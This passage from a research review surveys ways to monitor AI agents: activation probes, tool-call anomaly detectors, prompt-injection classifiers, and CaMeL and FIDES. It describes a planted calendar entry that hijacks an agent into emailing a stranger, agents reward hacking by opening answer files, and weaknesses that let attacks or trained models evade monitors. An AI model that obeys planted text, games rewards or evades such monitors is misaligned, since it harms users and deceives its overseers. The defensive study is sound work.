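Two studies have trained probes on tool calls labelled as right or wrong. The earlier one, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, January 2026), used agents that do everyday calculations such as loan payments and body mass index. For each model, the researchers took 2,411 tool calls from a public dataset, had the model generate each call afresh, and labelled it wrong if the tool or its arguments did not match the reference. The probe was a small neural network. Its input combined the last layer's activation at the tool's name, its average activation over the arguments, and its activation at the closing bracket.

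The alternative was to ask the model for the same call three times and treat disagreement as a sign of error, which needs no access to activations. The table also includes the accuracy of labelling every tool call as correct, computed from the number of correct and wrong calls in the probe's results.

| Model | Accuracy of trivial rule | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of repeated sampling | Wrong calls caught by probe | Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling |
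|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 95% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 93.5% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 94% | 62% | 45% |

Repeated sampling was more accurate than the probe on every model and almost never raised a false alarm. The higher recall that Healy and colleagues report for the probe is an average over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the probe had higher recall only on Qwen, where about two thirds of its alarms were false and its accuracy was lower than the trivial rule's. The probe's advantage is speed, since it needs only the computation that produced the call.

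Even these figures may overstate the probe's performance. For GPT-OSS and Llama, the detailed results cover all 2,411 calls instead of the 20% that the researchers set aside for testing, so they may include calls the probe was trained on. The reported rates also imply that, for Llama and Qwen, the two methods were tested on sets of calls with different shares of wrong ones, so the comparison is rough.

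In contrast to the Gemini study, Healy and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling activations on Qwen and found that accuracy stayed between 73.9% and 74.6%. The pooling method matters much less when the evidence isn't a tiny part of a million-token input.

In August 2026, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues published a broader test in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They ran 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 problems each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calls. They left out models that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong. For each remaining model, they fitted a logistic probe at every fifth layer, using the activation at the last token of the call.

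Probes on most models reached an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Scores were about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The middle to late layers worked best, which suggests that Healy and colleagues' choice of the last layer was not ideal. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on the largest models and 50% to 60% on the smaller ones. If one call in ten were wrong, fewer than a quarter of the calls flagged on the largest models would be wrong.

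Such a probe is most useful for mistakes that ordinary software cannot catch. A harness can reject a call with a missing argument or a word where a number belongs, but a plausible but wrong date passes every format check. Wrong values were the most common kind of error for most of the models that Yeats and colleagues kept.

They also tested whether a probe can detect kinds of errors missing from its training data. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented tools or arguments, and arguments of the wrong type, and then swapped the two groups. For many models, the probes still had an AUROC above 0.75, and results were better for larger models. This is good evidence that a probe can generalize to related failures. However, a probe for mistakes may not detect prompt injection, since a hijacked agent may write a correctly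 formed call that does exactly what the planted text requested.

The type of training a model has had may also affect how well probes work. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Probes on Hermes-3, which has the same base model but extra training in tool use, reached 0.72 to 0.83. However, the two models made different mistakes, which complicates what Yeats and colleagues present as a controlled comparison. Llama gave an argument of the wrong type in 37% of its calls and Hermes in 5%, so Llama's errors may simply have been easier to detect.

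### Tool need and tool risk

A monitor could act earlier if it could predict an agent's next action before the agent writes the tool call. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), working at the bank Barclays, trained probes to predict whether the next step needs a tool and whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk. They used GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on recorded multi-step tasks from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, and averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before each action.

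Tatsat and Shater then passed these averages through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as passwords or numerical data, but they can rarely do this for the original numbers. They fitted their probes to these features so that an auditor could see what had triggered an alarm. On the Nemotron test data, however, probes on the raw activations predicted both tool need and risk better than probes on the features.

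The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so always guessing the more common answer would be right about 51% of the time. When GPT-OSS itself ran the test tasks, it failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions.

Tatsat and Shater also applied the probe without retraining to the Berkeley benchmark, where it matched the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The error rates they report for the two agents imply that nearly 88% of the steps needed a tool. A rule that always predicted a tool would therefore have done as well for GPT-OSS and better for Gemma, so these results are not strong evidence that the probe generalizes.

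The risk probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a constant guess. It was right on 90.3% of GPT-OSS's tool steps and 88.5% of Gemma's, while always answering "low" would be right on 88.8% and 86.7%. Its results on high-risk actions are more informative. It identified 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, and about 70% of its high-risk alarms were correct, far more than chance would give, since fewer than one tool step in ten was high-risk.

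The labels limit this signal's usefulness against prompt injection. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk by keywords, rating lookups as low, limited writing operations as medium, and logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands as high. Sending an email would count as high-risk whether the instruction came from Emma or from a stranger's calendar entry. On Gemma, the features that most influence the risk probe mostly concern passwords and accounts, so the probe may partly be detecting the conversation's topic. A harness could still use such a probe to determine when to ask for confirmation.

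### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an agent, without any attacker's influence, cheats on the measure of success, for example by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, examines the large open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs on three common benchmarks for agents.

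The count depends on a broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory, but an honest agent might do some of the others, such as recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. High rates also make accuracy a poor measure of a detector, because where 96% of runs contain hacking, a detector that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time.

Goodfire looked for an internal sign of hacking by taking the difference in means between activations on simple synthetic code examples, which gives the same direction that a nearest-centroid probe uses. The researchers then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated this direction. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later. These passages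 have little in common with the code examples except cheating, which supports Goodfire's view that the direction represents a general concept. However, because text about cheating can activate the direction, an agent might set off an alarm just by reading an article about rigged benchmarks.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes also worked well on data outside their training set. Catching those hacks would be a considerable advantage if models can control what they write down. A workshop paper, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, supports part of Goodfire's claim. It found that activations reliably separated reward hacking from harmless behavior in several families of fine-tuned models, often early in the model's reasoning.

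But a probe adds little when the cheating is obvious in the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model was trained on arithmetic with a scoring program that contained a deliberate loophole. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks such as matching strings in the answer. The model had learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment could not test the subtle cases for which Goodfire recommends probes.

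In November, Goodfire used a probe as part of the reward in training. Booth reports in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, 2026) that the company gave models math puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. The test models were about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Training against a probe could also undermine monitoring, because a model might learn to cheat in a way the probe no longer detects. Keenan and colleagues showed that training can hide a backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector.

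### Readable rules

The thousands of weights in a dense probe don't show what it detects, so Goodfire had to search for text that activated its direction. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, November 2026) replaces the weights with a short logical rule. Its system, GateWatch, records whether a sparse-autoencoder feature was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice, then combines a few of these yes-or-no facts with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. A rule for spam might raise an alarm if a feature for commercial offers was active anywhere and a feature for personal names was inactive at the last token. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

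Spanioli and David tested such rules on Gemma-2-9B with 24 classification tasks, including spam, clickbait and review sentiment. Rules with at most five logic gates used 3.8 features on average and reached a mean accuracy of 80.5%. A probe on all 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder reached 81.7%, and the best dense probe on raw activations reached 83.8%. A rule needed about 26 KiB of memory, compared with 113 KiB for the smallest dense probe and 115,261 KiB for the full sparse-autoencoder probe.

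The accuracy comparison favors GateWatch because its rules could draw on every token and all 42 layers, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. Restricted to that same activation, the rules fell to 74.0%, 7.6 points behind the sparse-autoencoder probe. Spanioli and David also trained ordinary classifiers on the features that GateWatch had selected, which did no better than the rules. Using logical rules therefore lost almost no accuracy once the features were chosen, and access to more of the model closed most of the gap to the sparse-autoencoder probe. Nobody has yet shown how a dense probe with equal access and memory would compare.

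Spanioli and David measured how much monitoring slows a model by running 1,000 monitors simultaneously alongside it on a single A100 graphics processor. No type of monitor slowed the model much when each used only one layer and one token. When they used all layers and tokens, GateWatch kept 97% to 98% of the model's normal throughput, while small neural-network probes and sparse-autoencoder probes kept 66% to 81%. Plain logistic probes kept 95% to 96% when they used GateWatch's method of processing each layer as the model computes it. An operator with a handful of logistic probes would therefore gain little throughput by switching to GateWatch. Some monitors had random or synthetic contents, so the test measures only their effect on throughput.

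The rules make it easier to notice when a monitor relies on a shortcut in its training data. But understanding the rules depends on feature descriptions that a language model wrote, and some of these are vague or wrong.

None of the 24 tasks involved a live agent, and the pattern of errors gives some reason to doubt that the results would carry over to agents. The rules beat the full sparse-autoencoder probe by an average of 2.6 points on the 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text. They trailed it by 5.6 points on the 11 tasks where the answer depends on how parts of the text relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Whether `send_email` is wrong in the yoga case also depends on how the call relates to what Emma asked for.

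## Monitoring tool calls

A tool-call monitor can check that relation directly by comparing the finished call to `send_email` with Emma's question. But some monitors check only the tool's name or the order of the calls, and some never receive the question.

### Four kinds of monitor in the yoga case

The simplest monitor is a set of fixed rules on tools and their arguments. Whoever writes the rules must know the tools and decide which uses are acceptable, but needs no examples of attacks or normal runs. The harness can apply the rules before it executes a call. Sinha tested a rule that checks the proposed tool against a list of unsafe ones, and it trivially caught the unsafe call once the call was visible. In Emma's case, a rule that holds every email for her approval would stop the one to the stranger, but it would also hold the meeting summary she wants a client to have. Costa, Köpf and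 colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that such requests for approval can lead to confirmation fatigue.

A stricter rule might allow only tools that the request mentions. This would block the email, but also the first step of the task, since Emma never asked for today's date. *AgentArmor* (2025) uses almost the same calendar request to illustrate tasks with unstated steps. Before the agent starts, a more flexible method has a language model remove the tools that the task shouldn't need. In tests by Costa and colleagues with GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks in AgentDojo from 152 to 20. The method offers little protection when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tool.

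An anomaly detector fitted to normal runs can check each tool call before it executes, or a whole run after it ends. If Emma's assistant had only answered questions about her calendar, sending an email after a calendar search would stand out. But if she often asks it to look up a meeting and email the participants, that order of calls is normal, and the detector also has to check what the calls contain.

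Classifiers trained on content need labelled examples of harmless and malicious text. Some read each tool result before the agent does, so they could remove the calendar listing in time. These act earliest, but they can only detect that a result contains malicious text, not whether the agent has committed to following it. Others read the calls together with the results and may have to wait until the session ends.

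A language model can also review the record. It needs instructions and enough of the record to judge, but no training examples. Given Emma's question and the finished call, it could conclude that finding a yoga class doesn't require an email to a stranger. The harness can wait for its verdict before executing the call, which slows the agent, or the review can happen afterwards. If the reviewer also reads the calendar listing, the planted entry may influence its verdict.

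### TraceAegis

TraceAegis, the anomaly detector by Liu and colleagues, learns from the logs of a gateway between an agent and its tools. One of their test agents does triage for a clinic. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, then gets a checklist from each recommended department.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in a hierarchy. Each tool starts at the level matching its earliest position in any normal run, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. For example, with two patients who both have ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent might contact orthopedics before psychiatry for one and after it for the other. Each department comes third in one run, so both go on the third level, where their order doesn't matter.

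The next step splits every run into units with one tool from each level. A run that contacts both departments becomes two units, keywords → recommendation → orthopedics and keywords → recommendation → psychiatry. A language model then writes a rule stating the conditions under which each unit occurs, and merges the rules of units with the same tools. If knee pain led to orthopedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the merged rule accepts either symptom.

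TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way and flags it if any unit never occurred in the normal runs. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions match the rules. This can catch an agent sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the calls come in the usual order. The check is lenient, since one similar item is enough to match a set of conditions and an empty value matches anything.

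Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with mismatched content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models reviewing runs on their own. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply 300 harmless test runs per agent.

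| Model and method | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: harmless runs flagged | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, reviewer | 78% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reviewer | 78% | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, reviewer | 76% | 52% | 35% | 1% |
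| Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

TraceAegis caught more anomalies with every model but usually raised more false alarms. The gain was largest for purchase requests with a familiar sequence but mismatched content, where GPT-OSS caught 13 of 150 as a reviewer and 130 with TraceAegis. A reviewer can't be expected to know which division of a company buys which item, but the normal runs contain that information. Some of the advantage may therefore come from access to those runs, which Liu and colleagues do not mention giving to the reviewers.

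The hierarchy contributed more than the rules about conditions. When Liu and colleagues removed the hierarchy from the clinic detector with GPT-OSS, recall fell from 97% to 58% and precision from 93% to 44%, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. When they removed the conditions instead, recall was 92% and precision was 87%.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company whose own security team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the code at runtime. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 sequences disturbed in this way, or 94%. They give no false-positive rate for this test, so it is unclear how many alarms the company would have had to investigate on an ordinary day.

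All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which makes unusual sequences easiest to detect. Emma's assistant has no such workflow. If it searches the calendar before sending an email in some runs and afterwards in others, the algorithm puts both tools on one level and no longer checks their order. The hijacked yoga run could then consist entirely of familiar units, so only the check of conditions could catch it. That check can't compare the email with Emma's question, because the gateway logs don't contain the question.

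### Tool-call traffic under the Model Context Protocol

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested which information in a session reveals an attack. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks and contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker falsified a call's arguments, a tool's result or both. The sessions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

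Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per call. One type of edge connects consecutive calls. Another connects a call to a later one when text from the start of the first call's result reappears in the later call's arguments, which suggests that data flowed between them. In the hijacked yoga run, the stranger's address comes from the planted calendar entry, so the revealing connection runs from the calendar listing to the email. Zavrak's method would probably miss this connection because it uses only the first few words of a result and skips results longer than 1,000 characters.

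Each node had one of two sets of features, metadata or content. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. The content features were sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of up to 512 characters each of the arguments and the response.

A graph neural network updates each node's features with those of its neighbors, so its classification can reflect how the calls connect. Zavrak compared such networks with simpler classifiers that received only the mean and maximum of the embeddings across a session. The simpler classifiers included tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The table shows results on tasks that were not in the training data.

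| Features | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Content | Best graph neural network | 0.917 |
| Content | Small neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content | Random forest (tree ensemble) | 0.974 |
| Content | XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.975 |

The content of the calls mattered far more than the graph. Without any information about the order of the calls, XGBoost caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of harmless ones. This fits the attacks in RAS-Eval, which mostly change what a call or result contains rather than which tools the agent uses. But the yoga attack adds a call, and many of the anomalies Liu and colleagues built for TraceAegis change the sequence. Zavrak's results are therefore weak evidence against monitoring the order of calls in general.

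How the data was split affected the scores almost as much as the choice of features. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training and test data, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the task from its tools. A graph network using metadata reached an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The difference was smaller for content features, at 0.992 and 0.891. A high score from a random split may therefore be a poor guide to how a monitor will handle a new kind of request.

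Even with the stricter split, a classifier that reads content might partly be recognizing the writing style of GLM-4-Flash, because that one model produced all the attacked sessions, while the harmless ones came from eight models. Zavrak checked that metadata did not identify the model, but style would still show up in the content. On ATBench, a second dataset with about 1,000 hand-checked sessions and over 2,000 tools, the best AUROC was only 0.784. The random forest that achieved it caught 61% of unsafe sessions and flagged 21% of safe ones. ATBench's attacks were subtler and its sessions shorter, which could explain the drop even if the earlier results did not depend on GLM's style.

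Attacks that falsified only the arguments were the hardest to find in RAS-Eval. In one training run, a graph network caught 37% of them, compared with 82% of attacks that falsified only the results. Zavrak also tried training a network on harmless sessions before adding labelled attacks, but this brought no consistent benefit. With 5% of the labels, that network reached an AUROC of 0.556, compared with 0.707 for one trained only on the labelled sessions.

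Zavrak's classifiers need the complete session, so they suit audits and investigations. In the yoga case, the email would already have left.

### Screening tool results before the agent reads them

A classifier that screens each tool result can act in time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026; this Liu did not work on TraceAegis) compared fifteen such classifiers and two language models acting as judges. To get realistic text, Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Running the calls without planted text gave results that were certain to be harmless, and repeating them with planted text showed which results the attack had changed.

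The table shows how many injections some of these monitors caught when Liu set their thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. BIPIA is the benchmark of planted instructions that Min and colleagues used.

| Monitor | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
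| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55% | 78% | 8% |

PIGuard was the best monitor on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data explain much of this, because they include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard detected those 53 no better inside tool results than the other nine. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text resembling an agent's inputs, did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. The form of the training text therefore seems to matter more than familiarity with particular attacks. These results are also a reason to be cautious about those of Min and colleagues, who tested injections only on BIPIA.

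False alarms were more predictable, since a monitor that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. On AgentDojo, PIGuard at its standard threshold flagged 30% of harmless results, including a message that read only "Password updated.", while Horizon-Labs flagged none. Because one flagged result can stop a task, PIGuard would have disrupted 60% of the tasks.

The two judges received the user's request along with one tool result and had to say whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Even with the request, they did not outperform the best classifiers. But both judges were small models, and Liu notes that the question's wording covers only some attack goals. Some of the judges' low scores on BIPIA may be because it includes attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by encoding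 the answer.

All these detection rates would probably be lower in practice, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless data used for the test, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitor.

### Google's review of agent activity

Google sells this kind of monitoring as a service that runs outside the agent's loop. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service reads logs and traces asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for a verdict. The first layer uses statistics and small machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second reasons about those sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

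This design keeps the agent fast and runs the more thorough analysis on fewer sessions, but a session that the first layer classifies as ordinary doesn't get that analysis. In the yoga case, the security team would receive a finding after the email had gone out. That could still help them remove the calendar entry, warn other users or search for similar cases. The service also needs logs with the full text of prompts and responses. This makes sense in light of Zavrak's results with metadata, but it means the logs contain a large amount of sensitive text.

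The service covers tool misuse (including indirect prompt injection), abuse of privileges, agents that abandon their role, endless loops and excessive use of computing resources. Several of these can happen without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate service that checks for known threats such as malicious programs and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider control of a machine's command line).

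Detecting faults is a different aim from detecting attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, define an anomaly as anything that interrupts a task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. The calendar case from *ToolSafe* meets this definition because the agent failed the user's task, reporting in its final message only that it sent the email. But a hijacked agent that emailed the stranger and then correctly answered Emma's question would be normal under a literal reading of the definition.

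Agent Anomaly Detection is available on request for agents that are built with Google's Python development kit and whose logs are stored in the United States. Google Cloud's documentation is evidence that companies now deploy such monitors. It does not name the model that produces the verdicts, and it gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it is not evidence that the monitors work.

### Preventing injections by design

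The systems CaMeL and FIDES limit what untrusted text can influence, so they don't need to recognize an attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the actions without reading untrusted data and a second model, which has no tools, processes that data.

In CaMeL, the planning model sees the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. For Emma's question, the program might look like this:

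```
today  = get_current_day()
events = search_calendar_events("Yoga Class")
answer = ask_second_model("When is the next class?", today, events)
```

The planted entry reaches only the second model. It may cause that model to give Emma the wrong time, but it can't add an email to the program. Untrusted data can still determine which branch the program takes if the planner wrote more than one.

When the user does want to send an email, the program contains the call, and an attacker could try to change the recipient or the text. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), software outside both models checks this history against a security policy before every tool call and can block a call that uses an address taken from an untrusted document.

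*Open Challenges* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on a version of AgentDojo in which agents delegate work to other agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The protection can fail when one agent passes untrusted text to another as part of a request, because the second agent then treats the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced the success rate to 0.0%. The change made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models.

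CaMeL also needs more computation than an agent without a defense. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide on each step as it goes. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Only people who may read all the sources may read a text that combines them. If Emma and Michael may read one document and Emma and Sara another, only Emma may read a text that draws on both.

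When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. In the yoga case, the planner might see the time of each class but not the descriptions, which is enough to answer Emma. The planner can open a description, but its context becomes untrusted once it does. A policy that allows emails only from a trusted context would then block the attacker's email, however convincing the planted text was. The planner can also pass a variable to the second model for a summary and send the result on without reading it.

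With such policies in force, none of the attacks that Costa and colleagues tried on AgentDojo succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The benchmark's own checks counted three successes, which the researchers dismissed after inspecting them. More importantly, they marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Operators don't know in advance where attacks will appear, so the result shows that FIDES enforces its labels, but not that operators will assign them correctly.

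The next table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, while FIDES completed 50%. Hiding data in variables let FIDES complete more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

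Neither design guarantees that the second model processes the data correctly. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells that model to produce an empty summary. The agent then makes the calls the user wanted, but with the wrong content, and only a monitor that checks the content could detect the error.

A better model can't remove all of the loss either, because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. In many of the bank tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions inside, for example to make a payment. Once the planner has read the file, FIDES blocks the payment whether the instructions are genuine or planted. An operator who wants such tasks completed has to let the file influence the agent's actions, and then needs a way to detect planted instructions.

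## The difference between reading an attack and obeying it

Detecting a planted instruction does not show whether the agent will obey it, since agents ignore many that they read. Emma's question about her yoga class can lead to three kinds of run. In a clean run, the calendar has no planted entry. In an attacked but safe run, the agent reads the planted entry but still answers Emma's question. In an unsafe run, it reads the entry and writes the call to `send_email`.

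The agent reads the planted entry in both kinds of attacked run (exposure), but it makes the attacker's call only in the unsafe kind (commitment). A monitor that raises an alarm at every planted entry will be early in every unsafe run, so a long lead time before the call is useful only if the monitor also tends to stay silent when the agent is going to ignore the entry.

### How a detector can score well without predicting behavior

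Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 whenever the agent has read planted text and 0 otherwise. It separates attacked runs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But every attacked run scores 1, so among those runs its AUROC for detecting whether the agent has committed to following the text is 0.5, or chance.

Comparing unsafe runs with all other runs gives an AUROC between the one for attacked but safe runs and the one for clean runs, depending on the proportion of each. With 141 unsafe runs, 99 attacked but safe runs and 40 clean runs, the detector's AUROC would be 0.64. With 10 attacked but safe runs and 400 clean runs, it would be 0.99, although the detector would be no better at predicting what the agent will do.

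The mix of 141, 99 and 40 comes from Sinha's main test set. It pairs 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment with six attacker goals, making 240 attacked cases, and also includes the 40 tasks without an attack. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a call that served the attacker in 141 of the attacked cases and did not in the other 99.

Sinha first trained a nearest-centroid probe in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from all others. The probe ranked every attacked but safe run above every clean one (AUROC 1.000 for exposure), but its AUROC for commitment was only 0.672 in the two steps before the call. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe runs, but also in all 99 attacked but safe runs and in 18 of the 40 clean ones. Once an attack was present, the alarm could not be used to predict whether Qwen would obey.

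The formula for this kind of probe shows how that can happen. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activation of unsafe runs and the average of all the rest, and this difference splits into two parts:

μ_unsafe − μ_rest = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) + (40/139)(μ_safe − μ_clean)

Here μ_safe is the average for attacked but safe runs, and 40 of the 139 runs in "the rest" are clean. The first part reflects commitment and the second reflects exposure. Exposure contributes more to the probe than commitment does if the shift in activations from reading planted text is more than about 3.5 times the shift from obeying it rather than ignoring it. Training without the clean runs removes the second part.

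### Retraining on attacked runs only

Sinha did this, using only activations from before the call. The nearest-centroid probe's AUROC for commitment rose from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The activations therefore contained information about what Qwen would do next.

The text alone did about as well. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the visible prompt, giving more weight to those that occur in few prompts (TF-IDF), reached 0.855. Qwen always picked its most probable next token, which helps explain the tie. The same prompt always led to the same call, so a text classifier only had to learn which prompts led to which calls.

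Each user task appears in six attacked cases, so a classifier can score well by learning on which tasks the agent tends to obey the attack. When Sinha kept all cases of a task on the same side of the split, the logistic probe fell to 0.795 and the text classifier to 0.780, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe scored between 0.81 and 0.95 when each of the six attacker goals was held out in turn, and the goal alone would give at most 0.63, so recognizing the goal does not explain the probe's success either.

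Acting on these monitors' alerts would still mean intervening in many safe runs. At thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe runs, the logistic probe also flagged 34% of the attacked but safe runs, the text classifier 39% and the nearest-centroid probe 63%. Their false-positive rates on clean runs are unknown.

Sinha also gave Qwen the same context and asked how likely it was to comply. Qwen's answers predicted commitment with an AUROC of only 0.615, but its answers to a similar question about exposure reached 0.985. The 0.985 weakens Sinha's conclusion that exposure is where activations have a clear advantage over text. That conclusion rests on a comparison of the probe's 1.000 with 0.908 for the better of two trained text classifiers, but Qwen closes most of that gap by reading the text.

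The next table shows how the monitors trained on the office cases performed on other attacked cases. One test used four other wordings of the attack, and the other used AgentDojo's travel tasks.

| Monitor | AUROC, other wordings | AUROC, travel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-centroid probe | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Text classifier (TF-IDF) | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Qwen's own forecast | 0.442 | 0.641 |

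The logistic probe did best among the probes on familiar cases but transferred worst. Sinha prefers the nearest-centroid probe for its stability, but chose it after seeing these results. With both tests pooled, the nearest-centroid probe scored 0.724 and the text classifier scored 0.723.

The tests are also small, with 33 unsafe runs among the other wordings and 15 among the travel tasks. One of those wordings supplied 40 of the 160 cases but 26 of the 33 unsafe runs. A monitor that only recognized this wording would have an AUROC of 0.84, higher than any monitor in the table achieved on that test.

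### Mistral and OLMo

Sinha repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, using two wordings of the attack, which gave 480 attacked cases per model. Mistral wrote an unsafe call in 167 of them and OLMo in 201. In the table, "usual training" means training to distinguish unsafe runs from all others, and the figures in parentheses are for user tasks not used in training.

| Model | Exposure, usual training | Commitment, usual training | Commitment, logistic probe trained on attacked runs | Commitment, text classifier trained on attacked runs |
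|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

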